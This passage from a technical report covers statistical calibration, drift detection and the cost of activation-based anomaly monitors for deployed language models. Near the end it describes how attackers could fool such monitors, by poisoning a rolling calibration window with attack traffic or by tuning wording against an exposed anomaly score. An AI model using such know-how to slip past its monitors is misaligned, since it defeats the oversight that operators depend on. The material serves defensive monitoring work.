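A threshold that suits one deployment can be badly wrong for another, as SALLIE's results on a new model show. The threshold has to be set using normal inputs, because nobody knows what the anomalies will look like. It stays valid only while deployment traffic resembles those inputs.

### Why the fitted density can't set the threshold

A threshold calculated from the fitted Gaussian model can flag far more normal inputs than intended. If activations in 4,096 dimensions were exactly Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance would follow a chi-squared distribution, and a threshold of 4,381 would flag 0.1% of normal inputs. But if the overall size of each activation's deviation from the mean also varied randomly by about 5% from one input to the next, the same threshold would flag about 24% of normal inputs, even though the fitted mean and covariance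 could be exactly the same.

A flow's density doesn't solve this, because the threshold depends on a tail probability, the total probability of all activations with a lower density than h. An engineer could estimate that probability by sampling from the flow, but the estimate would depend on the flow's accuracy in sparse regions, where it had the least training data.

A density model gives the data it was fitted on scores that are too low, so it is safer to check how high normal inputs held out of the fit score.

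### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a simple way to do this. Given n calibration scores and a new score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The monitor flags the input if its p-value is at most α, the target false positive rate. For example, if the nine calibration scores are 1, 2, ..., 9, a new score of 8.5 has a p-value of 2/10.

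The formula follows from ranking the new score among the calibration scores. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. When it is the k-th highest, its p-value is k/(n + 1), which is also the probability of ranking k-th or higher. The probability that p ≤ α is therefore at most α, and this bound still holds when scores tie, because ties only make p larger.

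The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. The argument holds even if the density model is completely wrong, as long as the engineer fitted the model to other data.

This guarantee covers false alarms but not recall. A monitor that scored inputs at random would also satisfy it, and its recall would be no higher than its false positive rate. A score that ranked anomalies below normal inputs would have even lower recall. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) notes that no theoretical guarantee on recall is possible without prior information about the anomalies.

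### How many calibration inputs

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 inputs. With 200 inputs, the lowest usable target is about 0.5%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result showing that, for continuous scores, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The last column shows the false positive rate that one calibration set in 20 would exceed.

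| Calibration inputs | Target rate | Standard deviation of true rate | Exceeded by 1 set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 2.1 points | 13.6% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31 points | 1.57% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.10 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 points | 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.12% |

With 999 calibration inputs and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest calibration score sets the threshold, so the standard deviation of the actual false-positive rate is about as large as the target. The relative error is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target rate, so getting within about 10% of a 0.1% target takes 100,000 inputs.

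Small calibration sets also affected LCF, the monitor from *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. In its prompt-injection tests, each threshold was set using 80 examples. For a target false positive rate of 10%, that sample size gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the actual rate was 13% to 19%.

An operator who wants more than an average guarantee can use a stricter threshold. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every threshold simultaneously for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046. A simpler rule for one fixed target α is to flag only scores above the highest calibration score. With n calibration inputs, the chance that the monitor's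 true false positive rate exceeds α is then (1 − α)ⁿ. For a target of 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% with 2,995 inputs.

### Many conversations at once

Someone reviewing a day's traffic may care more about the share of alarms that are false, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls. It sorts the p-values of all m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, at most a fraction α of the flagged inputs are normal on average.

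To flag 100 of a million conversations with α = 10%, the procedure needs 100 p-values of 0.00001 or less. A calibration set of fewer than 99,999 conversations cannot produce p-values that small.

Other ways of pooling p-values can fail because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. For example, Fisher's method sums −2 log p over a batch to test whether the batch contains any anomalies. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

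### Many tokens in one conversation

A monitor that scores every token runs a thousand tests on a 1,000-token conversation. If each test has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the tests are independent, the monitor will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of clean conversations of that length (1 − 0.999^1000).

Real tokens aren't independent. If false alarms came in runs of ten tokens on average, the same monitor would flag only about 10% of clean conversations. Calibration can treat each conversation as one input, so the engineer doesn't need to model the dependence between tokens. The monitor reduces each calibration conversation to a single number, using the same rule as in deployment, and computes a new conversation's p-value by comparing its number with those. A 0.1% target then requires at least 999 calibration conversations, however many tokens they contain.

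The choice of rule affects which anomalies the monitor catches. Suppose that normal token scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each rule below flags 1% of clean 1,000-token conversations. These are the approximate recalls for three made-up anomalies:

| Anomaly | Highest token score | Mean score | Highest 30-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token raised by 6 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
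| 30 tokens in a row raised by 2 | 31% | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| Every token raised by 0.2 | 2% | Nearly 100% | 31% |

A short-window average is a reasonable default for detecting a harmful passage of a few sentences, but no rule does well on all three. Running several rules together requires dividing the false-alarm budget among them.

The highest score so far also suits a monitor that has to stop a reply midway. It never falls, so a threshold calibrated on complete conversations remains valid at every token. A running mean can cross the threshold early and then fall back below it, so the engineer should calibrate its threshold on the highest value the mean reaches during each conversation.

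Long conversations have more chances to produce a high maximum score. If half of all conversations have 100 independent tokens and half have 10,000, a threshold that flags 1% overall flags about 2% of the long ones and 0.02% of the short ones. Setting a separate threshold for each length group would make these rates similar, but each group would need its own 999 conversations to target a 0.1% flag rate.

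### Combining layers

Adding up scores from different layers can hide an anomaly. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, an anomaly raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. If both scores are independent standard Gaussians on normal inputs and the shifts are 4 and −4, the sum catches 5% of anomalies at a 5% false positive rate. Testing the scores separately, each at half that false positive rate, catches 98%. Summing does better when the anomaly raises both scores slightly.

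Magesh and colleagues compute a conformal p-value for each score and combine the p-values with a procedure based on Benjamini–Hochberg. The procedure flags an input if any test is significant. The simplest version of this idea splits the allowed false-alarm rate equally among the layers, and it works however strongly the layers depend on each other. But with 32 layers and an overall target of 0.1%, a layer needs a p-value of about 0.00003 to flag an input, which requires at least 31,999 calibration inputs.

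*p-DkNN* (2022) averages p-values across layers because the layers are strongly dependent on each other. This works if most layers react to an anomaly. If one layer has a p-value near zero and the other 31 average 0.5, the overall average is 0.48, and the monitor misses the anomaly.

Combining the layers first and then calibrating the result takes much less data. The engineer can use any fixed formula, including the smallest of the 32 p-values, as long as they compute the combined score on a fresh set of normal inputs and rank the scores of new inputs against those. The calibration scores then already reflect the dependence between layers, so 999 inputs are again enough for a 0.1% target, although the recall still depends on the formula.

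### Detecting drift

Exchangeability fails when users, languages or products change, as the false alarms on Swahili conversations showed. A new version of the monitored model also changes the activations, but the operator knows when that happens. Before release, the operator can run the stored calibration prompts through the new model, generate new replies if the monitor scores replies, refit the density and reset the threshold.

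Gradual changes in traffic are harder to notice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested drift detectors on the scores of four safety classifiers. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or text in Singlish. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method also applies to density scores, since it needs only one number per input.

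In 86.8% of 800 runs, the detector raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window. The other runs failed because of false alarms. Every stream with a change eventually triggered an alarm.

This was a fairly easy test, because most of the later prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not. In a simulation where only some of the new traffic was different, the KS detector needed a share of 20% to succeed at least 80% of the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) managed it with 4%, after about 930 prompts. CUSUM adds up small excesses over time:

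C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k),

where z_t is the standardised score and k is an allowance for normal variation, set to 0.5 here.

Drift detectors also have to tolerate harmless variety in prompts. When Leong switched one classifier from uniform benign prompts to a mixture of chat, code, creative writing and longer dialogues, the KS detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. On the same mixture, CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run, but its false alarms hardly increased in another.

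Some changes don't show up in anomaly scores. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored language models that choose between fixed options. A CUSUM on nearest-neighbour distances between activations detected unfamiliar subject matter in 97% to 98% of streams, after about 12 inputs. But when familiar news topics became more or less common, it detected the change in at most 1% of streams, whether all or only half of the later inputs came from the new mix. When all of them did, a test on how often the model predicted each topic detected the change in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 inputs. The test's false alarm rate was 6% to 10%, above its target of 5%.

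A change in the mix of normal inputs can change an activation monitor's false positive rate if some kinds of input score higher than others. For example, if code produces more false alarms than prose, a rise in coding traffic will raise the overall rate. Operators should therefore track the mix of topics and languages alongside the scores.

### Tests that run indefinitely

Checking for drift every day with a 1% false alarm rate gives a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks are independent. Sequential tests control the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One version works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

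κp^(κ−1),

where p is the input's p-value and κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the wealth and a p-value of 0.001 multiplies it by 38. If p is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever happened before, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Ville's inequality then gives a probability of at most δ that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

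Conformal p-values that reuse one calibration set don't quite satisfy that condition. If the calibration scores are low by chance, every later p-value tends to be too small, and the error compounds. Leong ran 50 overlapping tests of this kind, each starting at a different time, and acknowledges that the long-run guarantee is unproven. In practice, the false alarm rate was at most 1% for every classifier, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS detector. The sequential test was less sensitive in some cases. When 20% of Llama Guard's traffic was different, it detected 13% of the changes, while the KS detector caught 97%.

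### Reweighting the calibration data

After detecting drift, an operator may want to correct the threshold before collecting new calibration data. Weighted conformal methods give each calibration input a weight wᵢ, the ratio of its density in the new traffic to its density in the old. With w as the new input's weight, the p-value becomes

p = (w + total weight of calibration inputs scoring at least s) / (w + w₁ + … + w_n).

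If the calibration set is 90% English and 10% Spanish, and the traffic becomes half and half, each English input gets a weight of 5/9 and each Spanish input a weight of 5. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the weighted set is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted inputs. Reweighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no Spanish.

The weights must be estimated, usually with a classifier that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Leong tried this on the 768- to 4,096-dimensional internal representations of four safety classifiers. For three of the four, old and new inputs were perfectly separable, so every calibration input got the same minimum weight. The correction then did almost nothing, and no error message revealed the failure.

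Leong measured how often a set of plausible labels contained the correct one, with a target of 90%. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised this rate on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong tested this fix on only one kind of change, and the labels changed along with the text, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

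Reweighting is also risky for an anomaly monitor because it treats the new traffic as normal. If the drift comes from a wave of attacks, calibration inputs that resemble those attacks gain weight, and the threshold rises when the operator needs it to stay fixed.

### Checking the error rate with a few labels

Drift detectors can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Human labels can, but they are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from another model. At each step they estimate the monitored model's error rate as

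human-judged error on labelled inputs + η × (model-judged error on unlabelled inputs − model-judged error on labelled inputs).

The two model-judged terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the judging model is poor. A better judging model reduces the estimate's random variation. The method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so checking it repeatedly doesn't increase the false alarm rate.

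Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 using the human labels alone. The default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

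An operator could track an activation monitor's false positive rate by having people check a random sample of traffic. This is less useful for tracking missed failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, a random sample of 500 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including one.

### Updating the reference and calibration sets

When people verify that a new kind of traffic is harmless, the engineer can add examples of it to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili. Adding them only to the calibration set is usually worse. If a new language makes up 5% of traffic and scores higher than everything else, a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold above most of that language's scores, which lowers recall for every other language. Refitting the density with some of the new examples lowers the new language's scores, and the engineer can then set the threshold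 using examples that weren't in the refit.

Reviewers mostly see conversations that the monitor has flagged. Adding only those conversations to the calibration set would fill it with unusually high scores and push the threshold up. The calibration set should be a random sample of verified normal traffic, with each kind of input in the same proportion as in current traffic.

Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments so that the monitor adapts to gradual drift, but without human checks the window also takes in attacks. Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 0.1% and a calibration set of 10,000 conversations contains 100 unnoticed attacks, all scoring higher than the normal conversations. A new attack of the same kind triggers an alarm only if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as its own. If the new attack is exchangeable with the 100 attacks, it triggers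 an alarm with probability 10/101, so recall on this kind of attack falls to about 10%. An attacker who can send enough traffic could cause this deliberately.

Operators can reduce this risk by delaying updates until people have reviewed a sample, limiting how much data comes from any one user, and keeping old versions to restore if needed. They can also test each update before accepting it. When Saeed and colleagues retrain their decision models, they keep an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on new data and lowers accuracy on older data by no more than five percentage points. An equivalent test for a monitor would require fewer false alarms on new normal traffic and no loss of recall on a fixed set of known failures.

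Such a test needs enough data to detect a real improvement. Saeed and colleagues used 80 new examples per update, and their rule correctly rejected every update that contained nothing useful for the model to learn. But with the larger of their two models, in all three runs, the rule also rejected an update that had improved accuracy on those examples by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because gains of that size weren't statistically significant.

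## What it costs to run the monitor

Scoring activations with a Gaussian adds a fraction of a percent to a language model's computation, while a large diffusion model can require more computation than the model it monitors. For most operators, the biggest expense will probably be paying people to check the flags.

### Counting operations

A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. (Attention to earlier tokens adds more in long conversations.) The full Mahalanobis distance multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by the activation's deviation from the mean, which takes 2 × 4,096² ≈ 34 million operations. Similar counts give the cost of scoring every token with other methods:

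| Score | Operations per token | Share of the model's own | Memory, 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,000 | 0.00005% | 16 kB |
| Diagonal distance, one layer | 16,000 | 0.0001% | 33 kB |
| Top 100 principal components, one layer | 0.8 million | 0.005% | 1.6 MB |
| Full Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 34 million | 0.2% | 67 MB |
| Full Mahalanobis distance, 32 layers | 1.1 billion | 6.7% | 2.1 GB |
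| Dictionary encoder, 65,536 features | 540 million | 3.4% | 1.1 GB |
| Diffusion model, 3.4 billion parameters, one pass | 6.8 billion | 42.5% | 13.6 GB |
| Search of a million stored activations | 8.2 billion | 51% | 16.4 GB |

One pass of the diffusion model gives the error at a single noise level. Averaging over ten levels takes 68 billion operations per token, enough to run a language model with 34 billion parameters over the same text. To justify this computation, the diffusion score would have to detect more than such a model could by reading the conversation. Computing the exact density takes even more operations. Luo and colleagues needed about 20 steps to generate realistic activations, and 20 passes take 8.5 times as much computation as the monitored model, not counting the computation for the divergence.

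Gaussian scores are easier to make cheaper. The diagonal distance needs about 2,000 times fewer operations than the full one, but it ignores correlations. A compromise keeps the top 100 principal components and gives all the other directions one shared variance v:

D² ≈ y₁²/λ₁ + … + y₁₀₀²/λ₁₀₀ + (‖h − μ‖² − y₁² − … − y₁₀₀²)/v.

The last bracket is the squared length left over after removing the 100 components, so the monitor doesn't have to compute the other 3,996 coordinates. This takes about 40 times fewer operations than computing the full distance, but it loses sensitivity in the directions of very low variance, where house numbers stood out from photographs.

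An engineer can also speed up nearest-neighbour search by sorting the million stored activations into 1,000 clusters and searching only the ten clusters nearest to the new activation. This lowers the compute from 51% to about 0.6%, but the search may miss the true nearest neighbour, and the memory requirement stays the same.

Scoring once per conversation saves the most computation. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, a single full Mahalanobis distance adds about 0.0002% to the computation, and ten passes of the diffusion model add only 0.4%. However, the monitor then scores one activation instead of a thousand.

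All these figures assume that the monitor uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Feng and colleagues took theirs from a separate guard model with 9 billion parameters, which needs more computation per token than the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. If an operator already runs a guard model, adding a Mahalanobis distance takes almost no extra computation, but adding their perplexity score means running another fine-tuned language model.

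### Why operation counts are not waiting times

When a model generates text for one user, the processor spends most of its time reading weights from memory. With 16-bit weights, the 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 GB. A graphics processor (GPU) that reads 2 terabytes per second and does 300 trillion operations per second takes about 8 milliseconds to read those weights for each token and about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Reading the 67 MB Mahalanobis matrix takes another 0.03 milliseconds. The monitor therefore adds 0.4% to the waiting time at one layer and 13% at 32 layers, twice the increase estimated from operation counts. Storing the matrices as 16-bit numbers would halve the added time, but rounding could distort the distance along the directions with the smallest variances.

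Serving many users together shares each memory read across the whole batch. On this processor, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once a batch has about 150 tokens. Prompts usually reach that point because the model processes their tokens together. Operation counts are therefore a fair guide to how long it takes to score prompts, but a poor guide to how long it takes to score replies to a few users.

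Very small calculations can also add delay, because the processor takes a few microseconds to start each one. Suppose a diagonal distance needs three separate steps at each of 32 layers, and each step takes 5 microseconds to start. The total is about 0.5 milliseconds per token, or 6% of the waiting time, even though the score needs only 0.003% of the operations. Serving software avoids most such delays by recording a fixed sequence of steps and replaying it, so the monitor's steps must be included in the recording.

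The monitor also uses memory that the server could use for conversations. Llama 3 8B stores about 131 kB of intermediate results for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The Mahalanobis matrices for 32 layers take up the same memory as about 16,000 tokens, and a million stored activations take up the same memory as 125,000 tokens.

### Getting at the activations

Serving software discards activations as soon as the model has used them. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes a plug-in for reading and changing activations in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, which at the time offered no way to do either. vLLM has had its own extraction system since version 0.18.0, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends it for training other models and for offline analysis. According to Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the first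 version of that system saved activations only for prompts and made the server wait while it wrote them to disk. Four layers of activations for an 8,000-token prompt took up 268 MB.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a faster tool that copies each activation into a reserved area of GPU memory and moves it to the main processor in the background. The copying step is part of the model's recorded sequence of operations, whereas the usual PyTorch callbacks interrupt that sequence and force the server to run in a slower mode. DMI-Lib slowed offline processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderately busy online serving by about 6%. In the developers' own benchmark, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, processing prompts in batches of 32 was 2.7% slower with DMI and 41.7% slower with vLLM's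 built-in system, even though DMI recorded more kinds of data.

These overheads are far above the 0.2% in the table, mainly because the tools export whole activations. All 32 layers of the residual stream come to 262 kB per token in 16-bit numbers, or 6.3 GB per second for a server that reads 24,000 tokens per second. A monitor that computes its score on the GPU exports only one number per token, about 100 kB per second. Reading fewer tokens also helps. *vLLM Hook* reports that the delay stopped growing with prompt length when only the last token was extracted. LCF, the monitor from *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, does both and stayed within 0.1% of normal throughput.

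If activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them, DMI-Lib can either pause the model or stop recording some requests. Leaving requests unrecorded is reasonable for research, but a safety monitor would miss whatever they contained, so exporting fewer layers is safer.

The reference set should come from the same software that serves users. Schmitt-Ulms warns of small mismatches between activations from vLLM and those from the Transformers library, which researchers often use. Even a mismatch too slight to affect the model's answers could raise every Mahalanobis score.

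### Before, during or after the reply

Computing the score at the end of the prompt lets the monitor stop a reply before the user sees any of it. This delays the first word by the time the computation takes, and it can't detect a failure that begins in the reply.

Scoring during generation can catch such a failure partway through. The server can avoid slowing each token by generating the next few tokens while the monitor scores the last ones, but the user may then see a few words before the reply stops. The monitor doesn't need to keep old activations. A running maximum requires storing one number per conversation, as does the exponential moving average in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which updates a smoothed score at every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a similar update for a probe that weights tokens by importance, which requires storing two numbers for each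 set of weights.

Scoring after the reply adds no delay and lets the operator run the monitor when computers are idle. Any harm may already have happened by then, so this works better for finding new kinds of failure than for preventing harm.

### What production probes cost

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of running supervised probes on live traffic. A linear probe needs 4,096 times fewer operations than a full Mahalanobis distance at the same layer, because it multiplies the activation by one vector instead of a matrix. In practice, both use so little compute that checking their flags takes more resources than running them.

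With two stages, the cost per conversation is

c₁ + e·c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Anthropic's earlier two-stage system used a small language model to screen everything and passed about 10% to a model three times the size. The small model accounted for 77% of the total cost, simply because it read every conversation.

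Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that using a linear probe as the first stage of its monitoring system cut the system's computation by a factor of eight. The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The full system adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It was also harder to break than the first generation, with one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

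A Mahalanobis distance could replace the probe with little extra computation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a second-stage classifier with 4 billion parameters uses 50% of the model's computation on the traffic it processes. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of traffic, the classifier adds 2.75% to the model's total computation and the distance adds 0.2%. An operator should therefore choose between a probe and a density model by what each detects.

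Google DeepMind's system uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. The researchers also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They accepted the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the remaining requests to Flash. When 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. These comparisons are highly uncertain.

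A density monitor can copy only half of that design. An extremely high probe score is strong evidence of an attack, but an extremely high anomaly score may come from a harmless conversation in a new language. The monitor can therefore clear conversations with low anomaly scores, but those with high scores always need a second check.

### Ten thousand false flags

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% and recall of 45%, roughly the best average in Feng and colleagues' tests, produces

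- 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false flags;
- 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 true ones.

About one flag in 2,200 is correct. If checking a conversation takes three minutes, checking all the flags takes 500 hours a day, which would require more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. They would also have to stay alert through thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The monitor is still useful because harmful conversations are 45 times as common among the conversations it flags as in traffic overall. A team that can read 200 conversations a day would find a harmful one about every 11 days by sampling flagged conversations at random, compared with every 500 days by sampling all traffic.

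If recall stayed at 45%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.004% for one flag in ten to be correct. Recall would almost certainly be lower at that rate. In a supplementary test of Feng and colleagues' combined monitors, recall was only about 35% even at a 0.5% false positive rate, and nobody has measured them anywhere near 0.004%.

A change in traffic can also overwhelm reviewers overnight. If Swahili suddenly made up 1% of conversations, Feng and colleagues' monitor would raise about 9,800 more false flags a day. With the 20 extra reference examples, it would raise about 760 more. Reviewers would see the cause within minutes if the flags were first sorted into groups of similar conversations.

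### Blocking, reviewing or asking a stronger classifier

Blocking every flagged conversation prevents 4.5 harmful replies a day and wrongly refuses 10,000 users. Companies appear to tolerate far fewer wrongful refusals than this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that a refusal rate of 0.38% helped limit the previous system's use, and the new system refuses 0.05%. Google DeepMind's researchers chose thresholds using a formula that weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Blocking on an anomaly score alone makes sense only where an unnecessary refusal does little harm, for example when an agent can pause and ask for permission before it deletes files.

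Human review avoids the refusals but is slow, so it works best for discovering failures that engineers can then train a classifier to detect. Sending flags to a stronger classifier first makes the workload manageable. If the classifier flags 1% of the harmless conversations it receives and 80% of the harmful ones, reviewers get about 100 false flags and 3.6 true ones a day, which take roughly five hours to review. The 1% rate is optimistic because the classifier receives the unusual conversations, which are harder to judge. At a 10% false positive rate, review would take about 50 hours a day.

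A second stage can only remove flags, so the system never catches more than either stage would alone. This is a problem for density monitoring, which is meant to catch failures that guard models miss. If the second stage is an ordinary guard model, it will dismiss many of the new failures that the density model flagged. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the guard model caught none of the insecure code, so using it at the same threshold to check the cases flagged by the distance would have caught none either.

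The second stage should be a capable general model that reads the whole conversation and looks for anything wrong. Its threshold can be looser because it receives so little traffic. Not every general model is good enough. Feng and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to rate conversations against a list of principles. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, compared with 2.8% for the guard model, but its average recall was only 18.2%. Today's best models are much stronger, and an operator can afford to run one on 1% of traffic.

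### Refitting after each update

Refitting a Gaussian to a new version of the monitored model takes little computation. Running 100,000 approved conversations of 1,000 tokens through the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.4 hours on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Storing the activations is unnecessary, because running sums are enough to compute the mean and covariance.

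The diffusion model takes longer. Collecting a billion activations from the middle layer at the same speed takes about 22 hours, and training takes about 57 more. An operator could keep the old diffusion model or dictionary and refit only simple statistics on top of it, but when EleutherAI did this with its flow, the result was no better than a plain Mahalanobis distance.

Human checking can cost more than either. If the monitor scores replies, the new model's replies are the right reference data, but they may contain new failures. Checking 100,000 of them at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Engineers can instead feed the old, approved conversations to the new model as text and fit the density to the resulting activations. The new model didn't write those replies, so its activations on them may differ from those it produces when writing. A smaller set of checked new replies can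 correct the threshold. A 0.1% false positive rate requires at least 999 checked conversations, or about 50 hours of work.

The operator can run the refitted monitor silently on live traffic and count its flags before letting it take any action. Anthropic tested its probe system this way for a month. For a density monitor, a flag rate well above the target would show that the reference set doesn't match current traffic, before the mismatch affects users.

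The monitor requires access to the model's weights, or at least to software that runs on the provider's servers. A company can therefore build its own monitor for an open-weight model it runs, but not for a closed model it uses over the internet. The closed model's provider could return an anomaly score with each reply, but attackers could then use the score to find wording that keeps it low. The company could instead run a separate open model over the finished conversation and score that model's activations, which requires a full extra pass.
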